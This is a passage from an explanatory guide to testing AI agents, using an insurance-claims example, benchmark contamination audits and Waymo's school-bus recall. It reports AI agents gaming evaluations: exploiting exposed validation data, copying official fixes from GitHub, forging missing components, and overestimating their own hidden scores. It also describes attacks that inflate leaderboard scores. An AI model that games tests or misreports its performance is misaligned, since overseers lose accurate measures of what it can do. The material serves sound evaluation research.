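Fixed sets also make it easy to check for failures that an organisation already knows about. After the output bug, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. SWE-Serve includes tests of features that already worked, so that an agent fails if it adds the new feature but breaks an old one. Yao and colleagues point out that finding a new kind of failure takes a lot of investigation, but afterwards a single run of the resulting test can check another patch for it. The claims insurer could likewise add graded bicycle claims to its set and use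 them to test every later version of the agent, but only after someone had found the errors among live claims.

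## Held-out sets: building, protecting and replacing them

How long the claims insurer can trust a held-out set depends on how it picks the cases, who runs the test, and what they learn each time.

### Choosing the cases

The simplest method is to set claims aside at random. This gives the test claims the same mix as the development claims, but it overstates how well the agent will do in use. If a storm in March produced 4,000 claims, a random split puts some in each set, so developers test the agent on the same storm they tuned it on. In use, the agent will handle claims from future storms. A split by time is closer to real use, because developers work with claims up to the end of June and test the agent on claims from July onwards. In a split by source, the insurer keeps every claim from a few branches or repair firms out of development. An agent that scores 98% on random claims but 93%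 on claims from unseen branches probably relies on patterns specific to the branches used in development. Test sets drawn from conditions the agent was not built for differ even more from the development claims.

Near-duplicate claims can make any of these splits unreliable. Two neighbours may claim for the same burst pipe, or a repair firm may send the same estimate with a different name on it. If one copy is in the development data and the other is in the held-out set, the agent can pass by repeating the answer. The insurer can group claims that share a customer, an event or most of their text, and keep each group on one side of the split.

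A case file may also contain its own answer. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tested whether AI models could name the file that a programmer had changed to fix a bug. They kept only 100 of 199 pairs of bug reports, rejecting almost all the others because at least one report in the pair already named the file. In a claims file, a handler's note written after payment would reveal the settlement. The insurer therefore has to remove anything from each file that the agent would not have had on the day of the decision.

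Then someone has to write the grading rule. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired set of programming tasks, sets the standard that every solution that satisfies the instruction should pass and every other solution should fail. For a claim, the rule might require the right amount, the right payee and a single payment. Two easy checks catch many mistakes in a grader. The reference answers should all pass and blank answers should all fail, as they did on the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues released.

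They also used a more labor-intensive check. When engineers revised an unclear instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its reference solution wrote a program from the new text alone. The revision went into the set only if that program passed the hidden tests. The insurer could similarly ask a second handler to settle each test claim without seeing the recorded settlement. If the two settlements differ, the record may be wrong, or the rule may allow more than one answer.

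### Turning a company's requirements into tests

Claims at least arrive with a recorded settlement, but much of the work that companies give to agents has no answer key. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, built 94 tasks with seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. Their method has four stages:

1. **Partner engagement.** The researchers look for companies with real tasks, paying customers and experts who can help to write the grading criteria.
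2. **Requirement elicitation.** Over about a month of meetings and visits, the company demonstrates its work, both sides agree which part to test, and experts supply or check the reference answers. One company said it needed Word documents converted to a data format. The meetings revealed that the job also involved identifying the phases of a clinical trial, extracting rules, matching form fields and checking constraints.
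3. **Task formalization.** Each task becomes a folder with a plain-language request, a settings file, the input documents and a grading program, plus reference answers where they exist.
4. **Iterative validation.** The researchers run strong agents on the tasks and revise the grading with the company, usually three or four times.

The requests are deliberately as vague as the originals, because working out what the customer wants is part of the job. In one task, the agent reads 24 résumés and picks six candidates for an internship, and the grader compares its picks with the company's real interview decisions. Those decisions may not have been the right ones, so a high score means that the agent reproduces the company's judgement, including any mistakes.

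Most companies have nothing this thorough. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 63% had little confidence in whether a model update improved their product. About 26% had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task.

### Development sets and sealed sets

Developers need to see failures to fix them, but each fix makes the test cases less representative of claims nobody has studied. The usual solution is to keep two sets. Developers run the **development set** daily, read its failures and adjust the agent. Only a few people can run the **sealed set**, and only for graduation decisions and scheduled re-tests. If staff open a sealed claim to see why the agent failed, they should move it to the development set and replace it with a new one.

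Telling agents not to look at held-out data is weak protection. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI research agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks. In the main experiments, the researchers kept the validation data out of the agents' workspace, and a separate program returned only a score or a single bit. When they instead exposed the data and told the agents to maximise the validation score at all costs, the result on the validation data was more than 10% better than on data the agents had never touched at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The insurer would do well to run its sealed set through a similar program and log every run, because the number of runs affects how far it can trust the scores.

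### How reuse wears a set out

Suppose the insurer fixes *k* versions of its agent before seeing any scores and tests them all on the same *n* claims. For a single version, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the chance of the score being off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the *k* scores is off by that much is at most *k* times as large, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, note. Setting this total equal to *d*, the chance of failure the insurer will accept, and solving for ε gives

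ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

With *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 0.05, the bound grows slowly with the number of versions, from 4.3 points for one version to 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000. The bound for one version is much wider than the 1.1-point margin of error for a score of 97% because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true accuracy.

Errors in the measured score are usually smaller than the bound, but they still matter when the insurer picks the version with the highest score. If 100 versions are all truly 97% accurate and make their mistakes independently, they will average 30 errors each on 1,000 claims, but the luckiest will make only about 17 and score about 98.3%. An insurer that chose it would expect 1,300 fewer errors a month and get no improvement. When the insurer later tested that version on fresh claims, the score would fall to about 97%, which would look like a decline in accuracy.

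A poor version can also pass a threshold by luck. A version with a true accuracy of 95% has about an 8% chance of scoring at least 96% on 1,000 claims. If the developers try ten such versions, at least one is more likely than not to pass.

All this assumes that nobody used one score to design the next version. For example, a developer could submit 100 lists of random answers to a simpler test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each list has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will score about 54%. The developer then reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50% and combines all 100 lists by majority vote. Each list now has slightly more right answers than wrong ones on these particular questions, and the vote adds up those small advantages. The combined list will score about 60% on the test but still get only 50% of new questions right. The score is off by 10 points, which exceeds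 the 6.4-point bound, because the developer used the earlier scores to build the list. With 1,000 random lists, the combined score rises to about 79%.

No honest developer works this way, but someone who keeps each prompt change that raises the score and drops each one that lowers it is doing something similar more slowly.

### Limiting what each test reveals

The vote works because each exact score gives away a little about the answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the developer and the held-out set and gives away less. The original compares the held-out set with the training data, but the proof also allows another estimate in place of the training score, such as a score on a development set. For the insurer, it would work as follows:

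1. A developer submits a version, and the program scores it on both the development set and the sealed set.
2. The program compares the gap between the scores with a threshold, such as one point, plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the development score. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the version has probably overfitted the development set. The program returns the sealed score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
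5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

In theory, the number of queries the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided few of them reveal overfitting. But the guarantee is of little practical use to the insurer. With the constants in the proof, answering 100 queries with a tolerance of five points and a 5% chance of failure requires about 5.5 million sealed claims, even with a budget of one. That is more claims than the insurer handles in four years. The proof covers the worst case, so the method may work well with far fewer claims, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

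Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions in which the host publishes each team's best result. The host chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and compares each new entry with the team's lowest published error rate. If the entry beats that rate by more than one step, the host publishes the new error rate, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, the host repeats the old figure. If the published rate is 3%, for example, the host still publishes 3% after an entry with 2.4% errors, but publishes 2% after one with 1.8%. Teams therefore learn nothing from small differences due to chance. In the worst case, the gap between the published figure and the best entry's true error rate grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of entries and n is the number of held-out examples. On an ordinary scoreboard, the gap grows with √k.

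The Ladder does not remove luck altogether, since the version that scored 98.3% by chance would clear a one-point step from 97%. It also reports only new records, so if the agent's accuracy fell to 90% on a re-test, it would keep repeating the old best. A second method by Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, suits an unattended system better. It answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent settled at least 96% of the sealed claims correctly. A long run of passes reveals very little about the claims, so the set wears out mainly through failures.

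### How much overfitting happens in practice

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years with much less damage than the worst case allows. The best-known check used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both by closely following the original procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. The models kept almost the same ranking, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the falls came from overfitting to the old pictures, later gains should have shrunk on the new set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

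Bertran and colleagues found something similar when AI agents did the research. Agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. In another experiment, a fresh agent received the training data and a description of the winning strategy, limited to 32 tokens in the strictest of the main tests. It largely matched the original performance. A message that short cannot carry much information about individual test cases, which suggests that the successful strategies consisted of a few familiar choices. When the strategy came from an agent that had exploited the validation data, the fresh agent did not reproduce the unfair gains.

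The reassurance is weaker for tests that report many scores at once. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that a single ranking has few new records, but with many criteria a developer can often set a record on some combination of them, and each record reveals more about the test set. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by combining random submissions, much as in the attack with yes-or-no lists. With feedback only on the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the feedback also included results on each task for any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task.

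The attacks used thousands of submissions, up to 32,768 on three of the benchmarks, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development runs into the problem. A monthly re-test adds only 60 runs in five years. The greater risk to the insurer comes from developers who try dozens of prompts a week and want separate scores for storms, fraud and bicycles. They need those scores to find weak slices, so it makes sense to compute them on the development set and report only a pass or a fail from the sealed set.

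### Contamination and the SWE-bench Verified audit

Contamination means that test cases or their answers have reached the system's training data. Yang and colleagues distinguish it from two other leaks, in which the system retrieves answers during the test or the test software contains them. All three could happen to the insurer. A supplier might train its next model on claims that passed through its service, the agent might find a test claim in the company's own archive, or an engineer might paste a difficult claim and its settlement into the prompt as an example. Yang and colleagues looked for all three leaks in nine publicly documented test configurations and could not rule out any of them. They confirmed leaks in four configurations, all in the test software.

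The most prominent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. An agent receives a problem report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests then check its solution. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set.

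OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. Another 18.8% tested for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the flawed problems amount to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. OpenAI was likely to find more flawed tests in this sample than in the rest of the set, because it had picked problems that its model often failed.

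OpenAI tested for contamination by giving GPT-5 the details of each task and having it question three other models for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact official fix for one program from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and staff reviewed the published examples. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce.

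Flawed tests and contamination make each other worse. A model that has memorized the official fix will pass the test that requires `get_annotation`, which a good programmer who has never seen the fix will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced the parameter the hidden tests required.

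The reproduced repairs are convincing evidence of exposure, but how much contamination raised the scores is uncertain. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that removing contaminated cases lowered the success rates of the ten leading entries by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a related set in several programming languages. Yang and colleagues compared SWE-bench Verified with similar bug reports from the same projects. GPT-4.1 included the right file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark's reports and 61% of the others. With only 100 pairs, the 95% interval for that 10-point gap runs from −3 to 23 points. The model may also have seen the comparison reports, since they were public too.

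OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set from Scale AI, as the replacement. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the set. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the required feature. In one case, a correct solution would have failed because the tests had preserved a bug. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best success rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

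Scale AI's own repair took 23 engineers 404 hours. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the set. They also found that one model had copied official solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once the researchers blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Some agents that could not download a missing component forged one. The new version cuts agents off from the internet and grades their work on a clean copy of the system, which catches forgeries made outside the submitted code. It cannot stop a model from remembering public fixes that it saw in training.

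Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the repaired set, so the full set can hardly rank the best models any more. But Dan and colleagues suggest it can still serve as a re-test. If an agent suddenly fails a task that every recent system solves, something has probably gone wrong with the agent.

### Replacing a set

Fresh cases are the most direct protection against contamination, since a model cannot have trained on a claim that arrived after its training ended, but someone has to keep supplying them. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add new programming tasks, but the last public set of LiveCodeBench Pro, which used to appear every quarter, covers July to September 2025. Anyone who wants clean questions for a 2026 model has to apply LiveCodeBench Pro's procedure to later contests. The insurer has plenty of new claims, and its main expense is finding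 the right answers to them.

A new set also makes old scores harder to use. In the ImageNet experiment, researchers tried to copy the original set, but the accuracy of unchanged models still fell by 11–14% on the new one. An organisation that simply swapped one set for the other would have concluded that its models had become much worse.

It can avoid the mistake by replacing only some of the cases. Suppose the insurer retires 250 of its 1,000 sealed claims each quarter and adds 250 recent ones. The same agent scores 97% in July and 95.5% in October:

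| Claims | Correct in July | Correct in October |
|---|---|---|
| 750 claims in both sets | 729 (97.2%) | 729 (97.2%) |
| 250 retired claims | 241 (96.4%) | – |
| 250 new claims | – | 226 (90.4%) |
| All 1,000 | 970 (97.0%) | 955 (95.5%) |

The agent handles the shared claims as well as before, so the drop in its score comes entirely from the new claims. The gap between the retired and new claims is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the insurer cannot tell from the overlap whether its business really changed, the new selection was unusually hard, or the grader was stricter. To find out, it could draw and grade a second batch of recent claims by the original procedure.

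If the agent has changed since July, the insurer should also run the July version on the new claims. If both versions score about 90%, the new claims are harder and the update did not cause the lower score. This works only if the old version is still available, and a supplier may have withdrawn it.

The insurer has to compromise on how many claims to replace. If it replaces all of them every quarter, memorised answers lose their value and new kinds of claim enter quickly, but no shared cases link one quarter's score to the next. If it replaces 5%, the link is strong, but only 50 claims reflect recent business. The insurer could reasonably keep a small core for comparisons over several years, rotate the rest faster, and put a version number on every score. The core will gradually become a less reliable test, so a pass on it should count for less over time, but a failure still needs an explanation.

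### Answers that go stale

Concept drift also ages a held-out set by making its stored answers wrong. *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues at Adobe, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked for last week's audience sizes. Any stored answer will be wrong a week later, so the researchers instead store a short program that computes the answer from live data when the test runs. An AI grader then breaks the agent's answer and the program's answer into single facts and counts how many match.

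The experiment compared the grader's verdicts with those of human experts on 53 test cases, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.43 when the grader had reference answers from code, 0.33 when it had the same expected answers as written instructions, and −0.38 when it had no reference answers, meaning that it tended to contradict the experts. The experiment is limited evidence that the method solves the problem of ageing answers, because the data was synthetic and the program in the published worked example retrieves a stored specification without recomputing anything. Even 0.43 is only moderate agreement, so the grader still needs human checks.

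An answer program suits claims where a written rule determines the settlement. If the insurer stops covering slow leaks, it can change one line of the program to update the right answer for every slow leak in the test set. A person still has to estimate damage when the estimate depends on a handler's judgement. The program should not read from the same table of policy terms as the agent, because an error in the table would make both wrong in the same way and the agent would pass the test.

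Recomputing answers, like replacing cases, means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If slow leaks make up 40 of the 1,000 test claims and the agent still pays for them, its score drops from 97% to about 93% although its behaviour has not changed. The insurer can keep the old answers and grade the same run against both versions. If the agent scores 97% on the old answers and 93% on the new ones, the insurer can tell that it missed a rule change and did not get worse at handling other claims.

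## Out-of-distribution sets: what they add and what they miss

Even a well-protected held-out set mostly contains the kinds of claim the insurer already receives. If one claim in 5,000 is a major fire, a random set of 1,000 claims will probably include none. An out-of-distribution set lets the insurer test the agent on such claims before many of them arrive or a single one proves very expensive.

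### Four kinds of set

| Source of the cases | Set for the claims agent | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| New places, users or dates | 300 claims from a regional insurer the company has just bought | The agent reads the amount from the wrong box on an unfamiliar form |
| Degraded inputs | 300 graduation claims with blurred photos, tilted scans and missing pages | The agent guesses an unreadable figure and pays, when it should ask for a better copy |
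| Rare but costly situations | 100 total-loss fires, many with a second policy on the same building | The agent pays the whole loss although another insurer owes half |
| Past incidents | 40 claims rebuilt from wrong payments, such as those to customers who claimed twice for one loss | An update brings back an error that engineers had fixed |

Claims from new places or later dates are the most realistic, but someone has to work out the right answer to each. Researchers use the same approach. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on satellite images from 2002–2013 and tested them on images from 2016–2018. They also tested wildlife models on photos from cameras that had supplied none of the training data.

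Degraded cases are easy to make, because a program can alter existing cases and the old answers usually stay right. The research set CIFAR-10-C, for example, applies 19 kinds of alteration, such as fog and noise, to the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The insurer would still have to check the answers, because if a blur hides the total on an invoice, the right response is to request a new copy instead of paying.

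For rare situations, experienced handlers have to search the archive or write cases themselves. To rebuild an incident, the insurer restores the file as it stood when the agent made its decision and records what the agent should have done. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) sorts image tests into altered inputs, related data from other settings, and classes or regions outside the original data. That scheme has no separate category for past incidents, which exist only after a system has been used.

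### Accuracy on the line

A score on unfamiliar claims is more useful if it follows a pattern. Miller and colleagues looked for one with more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They scored each model on ordinary test cases and on shifted ones, then plotted one score against the other. For many kinds of shift, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line after the researchers had rescaled both axes:

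Φ⁻¹(A_new) = a · Φ⁻¹(A_old) + b

Here A_old is a model's accuracy under the original conditions, A_new is its accuracy under the new ones, and a and b are the fitted slope and intercept. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 97% to 98% becomes a larger change than a rise from 50% to 51%.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted the line to ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. On that line, a model with 80% accuracy on the old pictures gets about 69% on the new ones, and a model with 90% gets about 82%. Miller and colleagues found that changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line without shifting the line.

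**Effective robustness** is a model's distance above the line, or its measured accuracy under the new conditions minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ordinary score. If a model scores 80% on the old pictures and 73% on the new ones, where the line predicts 69%, its effective robustness is about 4 points. The insurer could use this measure when it updates its agent. If the new version does better on ordinary claims but falls below the line on unfamiliar ones, the update has probably made it more specialised. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which further training on a specific task raised the accuracy of general-purpose image models but lowered their effective robustness.

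The relation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data does not hold for some shifts that matter in practice. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the test images come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The relation was also weak when simple random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images. A linear fit explained only 44% of the variation between models, compared with 93% for noise that had the same statistical structure as the images. An insurer that degrades its photos with a convenient filter may therefore learn little about how the agent handles real bad photos.

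Miller and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which the linear relation holds if the direction of the shift does not depend on the models being tested. The relation can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. It may therefore fail for fraud, because fraudsters can submit small claims to find out what the agent lets through.

### Estimating accuracy without right answers

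To fit the line, the insurer needs right answers for the new conditions, which are exactly what an unattended system lacks. Baek and colleagues found a way round this for neural networks. They measured agreement, the share of cases on which two models give the same answer, whether right or wrong. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of models followed nearly the same line. An organisation could use this as follows:

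1. Run a varied group of models on the old cases and on the new, ungraded ones.
2. Compute the agreement of each pair on both sets, rescale the figures with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line.
3. Check how closely the pairs follow the line. If they scatter widely, stop, because accuracy probably scatters too.
4. If they follow it closely, put the system's known accuracy on the old cases into the formula to estimate its accuracy on the new ones.

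In the ImageNet example, the agreement line predicts about 71% for the model with 80% accuracy, two points higher than the accuracy line predicts. Across the shifts where the pattern held, the method's average error was at most two points. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the line explains, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shift | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
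| ImageNet, rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photos, new cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Breast tissue, new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

The check in step 3 would have warned a hospital not to trust the estimate for Camelyon17, but it would not have provided a better one. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares such methods, found that they fail when subgroups differ in a misleading cue that models rely on. Agreement did much better within single categories of one image dataset, where estimated and actual performance had rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.92. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that such methods become unreliable under distribution shift because all their evidence comes from the models being tested.

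Claims agents may also share mistakes, because many of them run on the same few language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested detectors for cases where models agree on a wrong answer. One type had an AUC of 0.82 when trained on correct answers from the conditions of use and 0.71 when trained without any correct answers. When trained on correct answers from other datasets, it had an AUC of 0.64, which was worse than using none. The paper treats correct answers from live conditions as unobtainable, but the insurer can pay handlers to grade some live claims.

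### Tests on newer models

The straight lines come mostly from image classifiers of 2021 and 2022. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model that does unexpectedly well on one out-of-distribution set also does so on another. They trained two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scored each model at many points during training, on familiar cases and on seven out-of-distribution sets. They then took each out-of-distribution score and subtracted the score predicted from the familiar cases, which leaves something close to effective robustness.

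The results showed no consistent pattern. Scores on two sets could rise and fall together for one model but move in opposite directions for another, and neither larger models nor different training data made the relationship more consistent. One version of OPT scored 86.0% on one set and 49.7%, about chance, on another. Boglioni and colleagues studied a single task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the much larger models behind current agents. The result is still a good reason not to treat a pass on blurred photos as evidence of how a system handles large fires.

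Similarity between training and test conditions may be a better guide to performance. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) trained detectors of AI-written text on one language model's output and tested them on another's. The detectors did better when the two models' texts were harder to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.755 between similarity and performance.

### OWE-Bench

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Mercor, provides the most detailed recent evidence. It tests 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Each model attempted each task eight times. In one task, the agent writes a procedure that designs concrete buildings, and in another it speeds up a database. The agent can test its work on provided cases, but the final score comes from hidden ones. The solution is in much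 the same position as a graduated system, because both were tuned on familiar cases and now have to handle others.

On 21 tasks, Cole and colleagues could score the finished work on both sets of cases with the same rule. On their scale, 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable. Scores averaged 18 points higher on the provided cases, a difference they call the deployment gap. They then asked each model to read the log of its own attempt and forecast both scores. The medians below come from their results for individual tasks.

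| Provided cases | Tasks | Mean gap | Median gap | Share of the gap that models forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 | 3.1 | About a fifth |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 | 19.3 | 55% |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 | 14.0 | 27% |

The means alone are hard to interpret because a few tasks dominate them. On five of the nine tasks with similar cases, the gap was at most 3.1 points, but it was 54 points on one, which involves writing a shorter script to replay a database's changes. Among the tasks whose cases differed by design, two had gaps of 67 and 70 points, while the others averaged only 9. One of those two involves recognising faulty bearings from the vibrations of machines absent from the provided data, and the other involves filling cloud gaps in satellite images of new regions. The medians support the expected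 pattern better than the means do, although "similar" and "different" are clearly rough labels.

On the bearing task, every solution got a perfect score on the provided cases, so those cases could not show which solution was best. The models predicted that their hidden scores on these two tasks would be 15 to 18 points lower, at 75 to 82, but the actual scores were 24 to 33.

Across all tasks, the models overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points and forecast a gap of only 5.5 points. Their 80% intervals contained the true score in 55% of attempts. In half of the logs, the models mentioned a risk that their work would not carry over to new cases, but their forecasts for those attempts were just as optimistic as the rest. An insurer should therefore be wary of an agent's assurance that it can handle a new kind of claim.

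More checking on the same cases didn't help. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave two models another hour on two tasks, and in some runs told them to validate every change on the provided cases. Agents given that instruction handed back their earlier work unchanged more often (18% against 3%), but their hidden scores were no better. A likely reason appears in the analysis of failed attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol, asked to speed up a programming language, sped up the practice programs and measured its progress only on them.

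The provided cases did rank the models in nearly the same order as the hidden cases, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Part of the older finding therefore holds for 2026 models, namely that models scoring better under familiar conditions usually score better elsewhere. Gemini 4 Argon was an exception, placing fifth on the provided cases and eighth on the hidden ones.

The study probably makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary work, because Cole and colleagues kept only tasks on which leading agents struggled, and some hidden cases may simply be harder. On the concrete task, the agents' gap was larger than that of the best-known designs, but about half of that difference came from the hidden set's larger buildings.

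### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis. A car seldom meets a school bus letting children on or off, but a mistake there could kill a child. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped while the bus displays its stop signals, which include flashing red lights and an arm that swings out from the side.

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, some of the company's cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus and moved the car on.

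The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying still for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 police citations and no collisions to the defect. It declared a recall in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered the fix sufficient and declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

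Violations continued after the update. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that school officials in Austin had counted at least three. By late January, the Austin district had documented 23 incidents in all, according to Education Week (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, noting that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The inquiry involves 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026).

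The federal count shows that fixing the defect did not end the violations, but it doesn't prove that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, while the later period covers almost a year. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

At least one later violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

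A set of school-bus cases, run on every release, might have caught the August fault, but only if each test continued after the car stopped instead of counting the stop as a pass. Tests rebuilt from the 12 citations would be a good check on the November fix. They would probably still have missed the January failure, because a test of the driving software alone does not include a person who may give it a wrong answer.

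Waymo also tried staged encounters. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* describes a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven school buses. The Austin district supplied the buses, which came from different manufacturers. The district official said two or three more violations followed. The session included a good range of buses, but four hours can cover only a few combinations of traffic, signals and remote assistants.

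### Fixed sets and unforeseen failures

These cases support the main objection to out-of-distribution sets, which is that they are fixed too and cover only what the people who wrote them have seen or imagined. An agent that mishandles floods will still pass the set of 100 fires. Developers will also tune the agent to out-of-distribution cases, as they do to ordinary ones. The insurer can reduce the problem in three ways, though none removes it.

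The insurer can add a case for every new incident, covering everything that contributed to the failure. The case for the January violation would include the car, the bus and the assistant's wrong answer. Developers can easily patch a system to pass a single case, so the insurer should give them the original and keep several variants in the sealed set.

The insurer can also produce those variants systematically. Suppose handlers list ten yes-or-no features of a claim, such as whether the photo is blurred, whether the customer has a second policy, and whether someone else receives the payment. These features can combine in 1,024 ways, but six well-chosen claims are enough to cover every combination of answers for any two features. Those six could still miss a failure that occurs only when three features combine, so the insurer should test more than six when the claims are costly. If a feature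 should not affect the settlement, the insurer doesn't need to work out a new correct amount. It can check that the agent pays the same amount with and without that feature.

Finally, the insurer should read the results for each set separately, because an average over the four sets in the first table depends on how many cases of each kind someone chose to include. Suppose an update raises the agent's accuracy on the 300 degraded claims from 90% to 97% and lowers it on the 100 fires from 90% to 70%. The agent now settles 21 more degraded claims correctly and 20 fewer fires, so its average over all 740 claims rises slightly. But it mishandles 30 fires instead of 10, and fires are the most expensive claims of the 740.

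Results on small slices also need caution. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways to stop image models relying on misleading cues. For most of its datasets, the smallest groups in the validation data had only two examples each. A model could get both right by luck, and the validation scores considerably overstated performance on the test data. Even if a system makes no errors on 40 cases, its error rate could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence, assuming the cases are a random sample of their kind. For the costliest situations, the insurer may need to write or collect several hundred cases.

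If nobody has imagined a failure, customers will still encounter it before any test set covers it. Waymo, for example, identified its first known school-bus violation by monitoring cars on the road.

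## Sampling and grading live work

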